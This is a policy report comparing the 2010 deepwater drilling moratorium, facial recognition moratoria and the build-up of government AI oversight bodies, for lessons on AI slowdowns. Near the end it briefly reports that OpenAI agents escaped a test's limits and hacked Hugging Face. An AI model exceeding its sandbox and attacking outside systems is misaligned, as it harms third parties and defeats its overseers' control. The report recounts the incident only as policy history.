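On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing 11 people. Oil poured for 87 days from the well, which was nearly 5,000 feet under water. President Obama immediately ordered the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, to review its safety rules within 30 days. The review produced 22 recommendations on 27 May, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), and a six-month moratorium on drilling deepwater wells took effect three days later.

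Companies that service the rigs sued. On 22 June, federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium, saying the court would probably find it "arbitrary and capricious", Petroleum News reported. An appeals panel left his order in place. For almost three weeks the government had no enforceable moratorium, until Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a new one on 12 July. He cited new evidence and defined the new moratorium by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth. The litigation continued for two years after the halt ended. The Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, et al v. Salazar, et al* (2012) concerned whether Interior's response to Feldman's order amounted to contempt of court.

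The Interior Department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) lists three uses for the pause, besides putting recent safety reforms into effect. Companies would show that they could respond to another spill while BP's well was tying up so many of the available ships and crews. Officials would work out how to make blowout containment equipment easier to get, and investigators would collect evidence about the explosion. The suspension was to end by 30 November, and the Interior Department (2010) gave Michael Bromwich, head of the offshore regulator, until 31 October to report what he had learned. He held eight public forums around the country, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010), and delivered his report a month early. Salazar lifted the halt on 12 October.

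Companies could not start drilling as soon as the halt ended, because they first had to meet new conditions. Interior issued the first permit under its new guidance on 28 February 2011. For a company waiting to drill a new deepwater well, the interruption therefore lasted about nine months, twice as long as the official halt.

### What was ready when the halt ended

| Work | State on 12 October 2010 | Afterwards |
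|---|---|---|
| Break-up of the regulator | Under way | Complete on 1 October 2011 |
| Drilling safety rule | Announced | In print on 14 October 2010 |
| Workplace safety rule | Announced | One year for companies to comply |
| Containment equipment | Partly built, with more promised | A condition of permits from November 2010 |
| Further standards for blowout preventers | Only planned | Well control rule in 2016, with revisions in 2019 and 2023 |

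The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, collected revenue from oil companies, promoted energy development and enforced safety, and critics thought the first two jobs interfered with the third. Salazar ordered its break-up on 19 May, before the moratorium began. The department then hired a consultant for about $7 million and assigned more than 65 of its own staff to a task force, which found 49 ways the planned leasing and safety bureaus would depend on each other. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement opened on 1 October 2011, the date officials had chosen fifteen months earlier. The break-up took more than sixteen months, even though it went well by the standards of government reorganisations.

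The rules came much faster. On 8 June, less than two weeks into the halt, Interior introduced seven requirements through a notice to companies. One required a company's chief executive to certify that it was following the regulations, and another required an independent party to certify the blowout preventer, the device that closes a well if oil or gas starts to escape. The drilling safety rule in October made these requirements permanent and added others on how companies design and test wells. Interior issued the rule through an emergency procedure, and an official told GAO that the department had moved much more quickly than usual.

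The Interior Department moved so quickly that it wrote new rules before anyone had established why the well blew out. In the department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar wrote that the rules addressed the "suspected root causes" of the accident. A presidential commission reported on the disaster in January 2011, Interior and the Coast Guard completed their joint investigation that September, and the National Academy of Engineering followed in December. The main investigations therefore appeared three to fourteen months after the halt ended, although gathering evidence was one of its three stated uses.

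The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, objected to the wording of the October rule. Interior had copied the institute's technical standards into its regulations. The standards mostly told companies what they "should" or "shall" do, and the rule changed these words to "must". The institute argued that this could make some work more dangerous, for example by requiring crews to handle heavy blowout preventers more often. Industry representatives also complained that Interior was making too much policy through notices, which gave the public and companies little chance to comment. A regulator in a hurry will probably face both complaints, and the second is hard to answer without slowing down.

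### The containment equipment

BP eventually stopped the flow of oil with a capping stack, a set of valves that crews lower onto a well after a blowout. Few existed when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. By 12 October BP had agreed to share the equipment it had developed during the spill, and the major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a containment system. The Interior Department was still working out how to require access to such equipment, and issued its requirement on 8 November.

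Companies met the requirement by contracting with one or both of two new nonprofits, the Marine Well Containment Company, with 10 members, and the Helix Well Containment Group, with 24. Each keeps capping stacks ready on shore. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012) found that the equipment was mostly adapted from existing technology, which helps explain why it was available within months. Interior and the industry also developed software to predict whether a well would burst if capped. Companies strengthened their designs at least 12 times because of the results.

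The Interior Department was slower to develop its own checks on the companies' preparations. Its staff reviewed containment plans using a one-page checklist, which included whether a plan dealt adequately with removing debris but had no criteria for judging this. The department held its first unannounced drill with a containment scenario in September 2011, seven months after the first permit. As of early 2012, it had tested only a few companies this way and had no schedule for testing the rest.

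Even so, Salazar's arrangement was better designed than the one that ended the 2014 funding pause, when NIH resumed funding as soon as there was a written policy. Salazar lifted the general ban but required each company to show that it had containment equipment available before drilling. A company that was slow to comply delayed only its own wells, and Interior no longer had to defend a moratorium in court.

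### Inspectors, money and Congress

The regulator needed more people to enforce all this, and hiring them took longer than writing the rules. By June 2011 it had hired 30 inspectors but lost 15. By March 2012 it had hired another 13 and lost 9, for a net gain of 19 in almost two years. New engineers earned $30,000 to $40,000 a year less than they would have in the private sector, a problem that AI regulators share. The reforms may also have made inspectors harder to keep. Inspectors now had to watch tests of blowout preventers, which meant many more days offshore, and going home at night was one of the main attractions of the government job.

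Congress helped with pay and budgets only after the halt had ended. In December 2011 it raised the base pay of geologists, geophysicists and petroleum engineers in the Gulf region by 25%. The budget for that fiscal year also included $62 million in inspection fees, which gave the safety bureau most of the money it needed to expand. Officials had hoped to reach full staffing in fiscal year 2013, three years after the accident.

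Broader legislation stalled. The presidential commission wanted Congress to raise the $75 million limit on a company's liability for an offshore accident, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* recounts that bills on the reorganisation also failed to pass. In April 2012 former members of the commission complained that Congress had still passed no law in response to the spill.

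Training also progressed slowly. In a survey after the accident, only 39% of inspectors thought they had received enough training to do their jobs effectively. Interior announced a national training centre in June 2011 and planned a course of 25 modules for inspectors, but had drafted only one by December. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) reported that officials had decided in 2013 to rely on existing staff and contractors instead of building the centre. In July 2016 the safety bureau had six full-time training staff and still did not certify its inspectors, although two oversight bodies had recommended certification in 2010. Nobody had evaluated whether the higher pay was working.

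Other auditors' findings from about the same time were no more favourable. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the spill. Earlier reviews had criticised those procedures for having no requirements for planning investigations or documenting evidence. The bureau also had no written criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 it had made its regional environmental staff report to headquarters, so that regional managers could not neglect their concerns in favour of oil production. It reversed this reform in February 2015, putting the staff back under the regional directors without explaining why in its planning documents. Bureau leaders had begun several projects since 2013 to improve internal management but had successfully completed none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report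 finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*.

### The merger of 2026

The two bureaus lasted almost fifteen years. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum combined them in a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection in a separate office, so part of the break-up survives. Burgum argued that the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed mistakes by companies, not the structure of the old regulator. But the presidential commission had criticised both the companies and the regulator's structure, and thought that combining leasing with safety had weakened the regulator and exposed it to outside pressure.

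Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said one benefit of the separation was that it put a safety official in the regular meetings of department heads, where offshore safety had previously come up mainly after accidents (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). He thought a combined agency could keep this up if its managers wanted to. The loss of staff may matter more than the merger. The two bureaus had about 1,000 employees in April 2026, down from 1,500 under President Biden, and the administration proposed cutting the number to 874 while holding more lease sales and opening US waters to seabed mining.

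Salazar was able to create the bureaus so quickly partly because he did it by a secretary's order, and another secretary could merge them the same way. The safety rules proved harder to remove. Officials revised the 2016 well control rule twice, but Burgum's order states that the requirements on well control, blowout preventers and safety management remain in force.

In 2012, Interior officials worried that attention to offshore safety would fade. When the plan to reunite the offshore energy agencies reached Congress in April 2026, some members seemed unaware of it, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. That July, however, leading Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight.

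### Separating the halt from the accident

The halt probably had little to do with the break-up of the regulator. Interior's leaders were considering other structures before the accident, and knew that Norway had set up a separate safety authority in 2004. Salazar ordered the break-up before the moratorium started, and his staff did most of the work after it ended. Having fewer permits to review might have made the planning easier, but officials told GAO they were too busy with the reorganisation to write a workforce plan for the new bureaus.

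The first new rules also owe more to the accident than to the halt, since they came from the review that the President ordered right after the accident. Interior did not need to stop drilling to impose them. Companies in shallow water kept working throughout, as long as they followed the new notices. The halt kept companies from drilling new deepwater wells under the old rules while officials wrote the new ones. It also prevented a second blowout while so much of the country's spill equipment was at BP's well, without requiring anyone to build anything.

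There is a stronger case for crediting the halt with the containment groups. The accident made BP develop the equipment, but other companies could have left the equipment to BP and hoped never to need it. Once they could not get a permit without access to such equipment, they had a strong reason to pay for it. Interior could perhaps have imposed the same condition without a moratorium, but it would then have had to interrupt wells in progress or exempt them.

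Estimates of the halt's economic cost face the same problem of separating causes. Comparing Gulf employment before and after May 2010 would count losses from the spill and slower permits along with those from the moratorium. Daly (2010), in *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf*, noted that shallow-water drilling had also suffered, although the ban did not cover it, and that nobody knew how soon the lost jobs would return. An estimate limited to the rigs idled by the moratorium would avoid some of this problem but miss the effects of the months of waiting for permits that followed. A critical staff report from the House Oversight Committee (2012) treated the choice of a broad moratorium over a narrower ban on the riskiest practices as one of the government's most consequential decisions for people on the Gulf Coast.

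The nuclear industry's response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island suggests that an industry can create a lasting safety body without a halt. Federal regulators slowed the licensing of new reactors, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. In early 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Because these reactors were already operating, INPO had work for its inspectors however long new licences took. The presidential commission recommended a similar body for oil but recognised that the industry was more fragmented and that the model would need some rethinking. Frontier AI has few leading developers, which might make such a body easier to organise. But the utilities had just seen one of their reactors melt down, and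 AI companies that agreed to a slowdown before any comparable accident would need another reason to pay for inspections and accept the results.

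## Facial recognition moratoria, 2019–2023

In 2019 and 2020, two state legislatures, several city councils and a few large companies stopped some uses of facial recognition, an AI application that turns a face in a photograph or video into measurements and looks for similar ones in a database of known people. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 programs and found people of colour up to 100 times more likely than white men to be wrongly identified, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). By April 2023 there were five publicly known cases of police wrongly arresting a Black man because of errors in the technology or misuse of it. Two of the moratoria had a stated use for the time. Amazon hoped Congress would pass a law, and New York State wanted a study.

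### Amazon waits for Congress

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police from using its face-comparison software, Rekognition, for a year. Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that Congress appeared ready to regulate and that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

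When Amazon announced its one-year moratorium, Democrats in Congress had already proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and barred its use with body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. The House passed the bill in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did. Congress had not asked for Amazon's deadline and faced no penalty for missing it. Facial recognition was also a small part of the bill, so whether the limits became law depended on much larger disputes about policing.

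In May 2021, shortly before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" and gave no reason. Dastin (2021) noted in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* that there was still no federal law and that activists were asking for a permanent ban. Microsoft had said it would not sell the software to police until there was federal regulation, rather than setting an end date.

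Amazon's moratorium is still in force, but it covers less than the announcement suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived versions of the company's terms and found that the words "criminal investigations" were added about two weeks after the announcement. The FBI's use of Rekognition became public in January 2024. Amazon replied that the moratorium had only ever applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition had many other features. The FBI would not tell Computer Weekly whether it could use Rekognition's facial recognition features.

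AWS's May 2026 terms keep this wording and also set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match that could affect someone's liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of a particular person requires an independent review, such as a warrant, except in emergencies. A legislature might have written similar rules, but these bind only Amazon's customers, and Amazon can change them. AWS also promotes other companies' surveillance products to police, including one that tracks faces, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*.

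### California's ban runs out

California's AB 1215 took effect on 1 January 2020. For three years, police could not use facial recognition with body cameras, or ask another agency or a company to do it for them. The bill, by Assemblymember Phil Ting, had no end date at first. The state Senate amended it to expire in 2027, then moved the date up to 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center. The law did not require anyone to study the technology or draft a successor.

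Legislators held a joint hearing on facial recognition in March 2020, but nobody introduced a bill to extend the ban until February 2022, less than eleven months before it was due to expire. The bill, SB 1038, would have made the ban permanent. Senate staff found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police work. On 26 May, 19 senators voted for the bill and 9 against (FastDemocracy, *SB 1038*, 2022), but it failed because it needed 21 votes in the 40-seat Senate. The ban lapsed on 1 January 2023.

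Four months later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered two rival replacements on the same day. Ting now wanted to permit facial recognition under minimum standards, and his AB 642 would have required each agency to have a written policy and prevented officers from making an arrest on the strength of a match alone. Lori Wilson's AB 1034 would have restored the ban for ten years, which the committee cut to three so that legislators could reconsider the technology. The committee thought the research still favoured a ban, citing a 2020 Purdue University dissertation in which error rates reached 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. AB 1034 got through committees in both houses, but the ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists it as inactive.

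In 2024 another bill, AB 1814, would have prevented arrests based only on a match. More than 70 civil rights groups opposed it, and it died in a Senate committee that August. In *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) welcomed the result on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), although it left the technology in what they called a "legal grey area". They thought officers would easily find a second reason for an arrest, such as by putting the suspect's lookalikes in a photo line-up, and that a weak law would make facial recognition respectable.

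More than 20 police organisations had opposed restoring the ban, so each side opposed the law the other wanted. Neither a ban nor standards passed, and police could use facial recognition with body cameras unless their city forbade it, as San Francisco, Oakland and a few others did. The three-year ban protected Californians from one form of surveillance but led to no rules for the period afterwards.

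### New York waits for a study

The Lockport school district in western New York spent $1.4 million on a facial recognition system and switched it on in January 2020. Parents challenged it in court, according to TIME's *New York bans facial recognition schools*, and the district stopped using it later that year. In December 2020 the state suspended all biometric technology in schools, including fingerprint readers, and the legislature told the state's Office of Information Technology Services to study it. The moratorium was to last until at least 1 July 2022, and after that until the education commissioner authorised the technology, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination of the Use of Biometric*.

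The office published its report in August 2023, thirteen months after the earliest date the moratorium could have ended. The office seems to have weighed existing evidence and the views of people such as parents and school staff rather than run a trial, which would have been difficult with the technology suspended in every school.

Accounts differ on how strong the findings were. A legislator who applauded the eventual ban wrote in the New York State Assembly's *Assemblymember Wallace* that the office had found the risks far greater than any benefits. She described the technology as expensive, unproven and prone to misidentifying children and people of colour. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition shut out of New York State schools* called the report equivocal, noting that the office was fairly favourable to fingerprint scanning and had not examined the risks of other kinds of biometric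 technology.

On 27 September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition. She noted in her order that little information was available about its use in preventing violent incidents, Newsday reported. She let districts decide whether to use any other biometrics after considering privacy, effectiveness and parents' opinions. The study supports her decision on facial recognition and, less directly, on fingerprints. It gave her little basis for again allowing schools to use methods such as gait analysis, which identifies people by how they walk.

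### New Orleans reverses its ban

The New Orleans City Council banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, with no end date. At the time, murders were at their lowest level in decades, and police had just admitted using the technology after years of denying it. The council voted 4–2 to lift the ban in July 2022.

Council members seem to have changed their minds because of crime, much more than because of any new evidence about the software. New Orleans had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, the highest rate of any US city, and its police force had shrunk. The mayor, the police and a coalition of local businesses and civic groups campaigned for repeal. Jason Williams had helped write the ban as a council member, but as district attorney he told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool". During the debate, council member Lesli Harris asked a police sergeant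 how often officers had used it before the ban and with what results. According to Myers in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*, the sergeant had no information on either.

Two weeks later the council added safeguards, including quarterly reports from the police. The sponsors had wanted officers to get a judge's approval for each search, but dropped this when the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) quotes the judges' administrator warning that learning about it would "take some time". The judges had already had nineteen months under the ban, but no reason to prepare for searches that police were forbidden to request.

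The first results came a year after the repeal. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reported that police had used the technology 13 times in that period and made no arrests from it. The software suggested a name in five cases, and at least two of the names were wrong. The council had no figures like these when it banned facial recognition or when it allowed it again, and got them only after requiring the police to report.

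The figures also left out most of what officers were doing. Project NOLA, a private group run by a former officer, added live facial recognition to its camera network in 2022. Its system sent alerts to officers' phones when it spotted someone on a watch list, although the city allowed facial recognition only for specific investigations. The police paused the alerts in April 2025 after questions from The Washington Post, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending photographs to the group in November 2025. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, but an activist obtained the emails from the police department.

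### Ending by date or by condition

| Case | Who had to report | When it would end | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nobody | After one year | Police use could resume |
| California | Nobody | 1 January 2023 | Ban would lapse |
| New York | State technology office | After 1 July 2022, with the commissioner's permission | Ban would continue |
| New Orleans | Nobody until repeal | When the council repealed it | Ban would continue |

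The expiry date on California's ban put pressure to act quickly only on those who wanted restrictions, because police organisations could get their way by waiting. If the ban had had no expiry date, its opponents would have needed 21 votes in the Senate to repeal it, and only nine senators voted against making it permanent. An AI pause with a fixed end date would give the same advantage to companies that dislike it.

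New York's condition kept the moratorium in force when the study ran late. If the moratorium had expired on 1 July 2022, schools could have installed cameras more than a year before the report was ready. But the extra time also kept schools from using fingerprint readers. A condition can turn a moratorium into one of Barnett's indefinite bans if nobody has to decide when it is met. New York reduced this risk by naming the office that would do the study and the official who would decide, whereas Microsoft's condition depended on a Congress that had no duty to act.

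The design may not be the only reason for this outcome. Few schools had bought facial recognition, and a Long Island association of school boards agreed with the commissioner's decision. Police wanted the technology far more than schools did. New Orleans also had a ban that continued by default, but it lasted only until fear in the city led to a majority against it.

Most of these disputes were still open in 2026. There appears to be no general federal law on police use of facial recognition. Meanwhile, the FBI listed 50 uses of AI in 2025, including identity matching, up from 19 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up*. LAist's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) reports that California's legislature has failed five times to regulate police licence-plate cameras, most recently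 in 2026. Guerrero's *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the campaign for new bills in New York City that would restrict face and voice scans in businesses and homes, which the state's order on schools does not cover.

### Stopping use and stopping development

These moratoria barred certain customers from using facial recognition while most companies went on improving it. IBM also stopped its research and development, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, but its competitors were free to continue. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether governments could hold back every developer at once, or how much overhang would build up if they did. A city can also protect its residents from police cameras without anyone else's cooperation, but it could not protect them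 that way from a dangerous AI model that a company trained elsewhere.

The moratoria are more informative about the waiting periods that Amodei proposed, which restrict how a company uses a model it has already trained. Police found several ways around such restrictions. San Francisco officers may have avoided their city's ban by having another agency run a search. The New Orleans department dismissed complaints about officers who sent photographs to Project NOLA, reasoning that this was not a "use" of facial recognition. An AI company could similarly argue that an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in training software is not using it to build the next one. The New Orleans activist could at least request the officers' emails under public records law, which does not cover a private company's internal messages.

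## How fast governments have built AI expertise

A government that imposed a waiting period on new AI models would need people who could tell whether companies were complying. Britain, the United States and the European Union have been hiring such people since 2023, without a slowdown to give them more time. Their progress gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build regulatory capacity, and how much of the delay comes from a lack of time rather than a lack of money or political support.

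| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2026 | Less than a third of the British number | About 140 planned, in all professions |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand it |
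| Power over companies | None | None | Can fine them, since August 2026 |
| First public results | Model tests, May 2024 | Model test, November 2024 | Code of practice, July 2025 |
| Time from founding | 13 months | 12 months | 18 months |

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how fast AI was advancing. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce a month earlier. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, the department responsible had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became an institute in November and had more than 30 technical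 staff by May 2024. The institute now says it has over 100. By comparison, the US offshore drilling regulator gained 19 inspectors in the almost two years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

The institute has £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. No civil service can compensate for losses like that, so the institute depends on recruits who want the work for reasons other than money.

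The institute has become much faster at publishing test results. Its first published tests took thirteen months, but in April 2026 it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it.

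A six-day examination would fit inside even the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying out, though some faults take longer to appear. But Britain could work that fast only because it had spent three years building a team. A short wait is therefore of little use to a country that has not yet hired anyone to examine models.

The institute still cannot stop a release or require a company to cooperate. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both accounts may be true if companies discuss their safeguards more freely than their training methods, but neither describes a right of inspection. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In a letter dated 4 September 2026, the chair of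 the House of Commons science committee was still asking the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### The American centre

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency that had tested facial recognition programs. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and renamed it again in 2026 to include the president's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, and its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that those three companies have since made agreements too.

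CAISI therefore published its first test about as quickly as the British institute did, but it has grown much less since. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, and a loan from a government technology fund brings the total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calculates that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a funding ratio of about eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan.

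IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version, or $84 million for a fully equipped one, to carry out its tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP assumed that a technical specialist would earn $195,200, almost exactly the British maximum, and cost about $350,000 including overheads. Pay therefore explains little of why the British institute is so much larger, although IFP thinks senior researchers would need more than the normal federal pay ceiling.

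Hiring rules may explain some of the difference. CAISI requires US citizenship and in-person work, according to NIST. The head of the British institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who could have taken a technology job in San Francisco.

IFP writes that the federal government had over a year's warning that AI was nearing the ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own, but was still largely unprepared when Mythos was released. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks did not have access to the model. The agency was so short of money that extra time would have done little to help it.

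CAISI also lost some of its independence in 2026, when its work became most relevant. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic. Such objections make hiring difficult for any government, since most people with the right experience got it at an AI company. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

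In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal. The halt may not have covered Chinese models, because NIST lists a 16 June assessment of one. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House.

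Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money and influence. CAISI had little influence before. Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

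In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that new AI institutions might take years or decades to build, but that each step would create pressure for the next. One of the first steps he described was a federal requirement that developers notify the government of very large training runs. President Trump revoked the executive order that created this requirement in January 2025, four months after Belfield's paper. CAISI survived the change of government, but no statute protects it.

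### The European office and the postponed rules

The EU AI Office has legal powers the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Those powers took effect in August 2026, two and a half years after the European Commission founded the office. In the meantime, its main achievement was a code of practice that tells developers how they can comply.

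The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and companies are supposed to rely on technical standards that translate the law's general requirements into specific ones. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. The standards were not ready by then, and several countries were also late in choosing their enforcement authorities. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

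| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the duties to begin a set number of months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than these dates. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to be ready. Fixed dates remove the risk of an indefinite delay, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to either enforce rules that companies cannot easily interpret or postpone them a second time.

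In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC released the first of the standards, on quality management, for public comment, and adopted exceptional measures to finish the most important ones by the end of 2026. If they keep to that schedule, the work will have taken more than three and a half years. Companies would then have about a year to apply the standards before the first duties begin.

The postponement gave regulators sixteen more months for most high-risk uses, but companies went on selling the systems, which leaves job applicants and borrowers without the law's protection for longer. A slowdown would also give officials time, with the burden falling on AI developers instead, but it would do little for this part of the Act, which mostly concerns systems that companies can already build. The standards were late because experts from many countries and companies had to agree on them, which they would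 have had to do however fast frontier models improved.

### State laws and the people who enforce them

Several American states now require developers to disclose information about their safety work. Amodei says Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. Legislators could later use evidence from the disclosures to decide what to regulate. This requires state employees who can understand the disclosures.

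Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, while the attorney general enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will oversee the law.

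Neither agency had much reason to employ frontier AI specialists before these laws. Both now have to recruit from the same small group of people as CAISI and the companies. New York's short deadline will be of limited use unless someone on duty can tell from a company's first, incomplete account whether an incident is serious.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026. Outside auditors will do much of the technical reading, so the state may need fewer specialists. It will still need some who can recognise a poor audit, or its reviews could become as superficial as the Interior Department's one-page checklist for oil spill plans. The eighteen months between the law's signing and the first audits give at least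 the audit firms useful time to prepare, and they have a reason to do so because they can expect paying customers.

### Time, money and alarm

The British hiring record and the European standards both support the view that some of this work takes calendar time. Amodei thinks governments' first serious actions in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology, and a one-year slowdown would in principle let them catch up. But governments may build capacity mainly when a new system or an accident frightens them, in which case a slowdown would remove their reason to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing much happens until "some scary thing happens", and then there is sudden interest in strengthening CAISI.

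The dates of funding decisions allow a rough check.

| Date | Decision | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for the British taskforce | The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Before April 2026 | White House request of $27 million for CAISI in 2027 | No single incident |
| June 2026 | House committee backs $20 million a year for CAISI | Mythos, in April |
| October 2026 | Another £120 million for the British institute | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face, in July |

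Bullock's pattern fits the October decision best. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The committee chair wrote to the minister about it in September, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the money seven weeks later. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement with such incidents. However, the money was part of an annual budget due that month anyway, and the institute already had about 100 employees in May. The government had paid for most of them before anything went badly wrong, in response to new models and warnings about what might come next.

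The American decisions fit less well. According to IFP, the administration prepared its request for $27 million before Mythos came out. After Mythos, the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law but approved a smaller sum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

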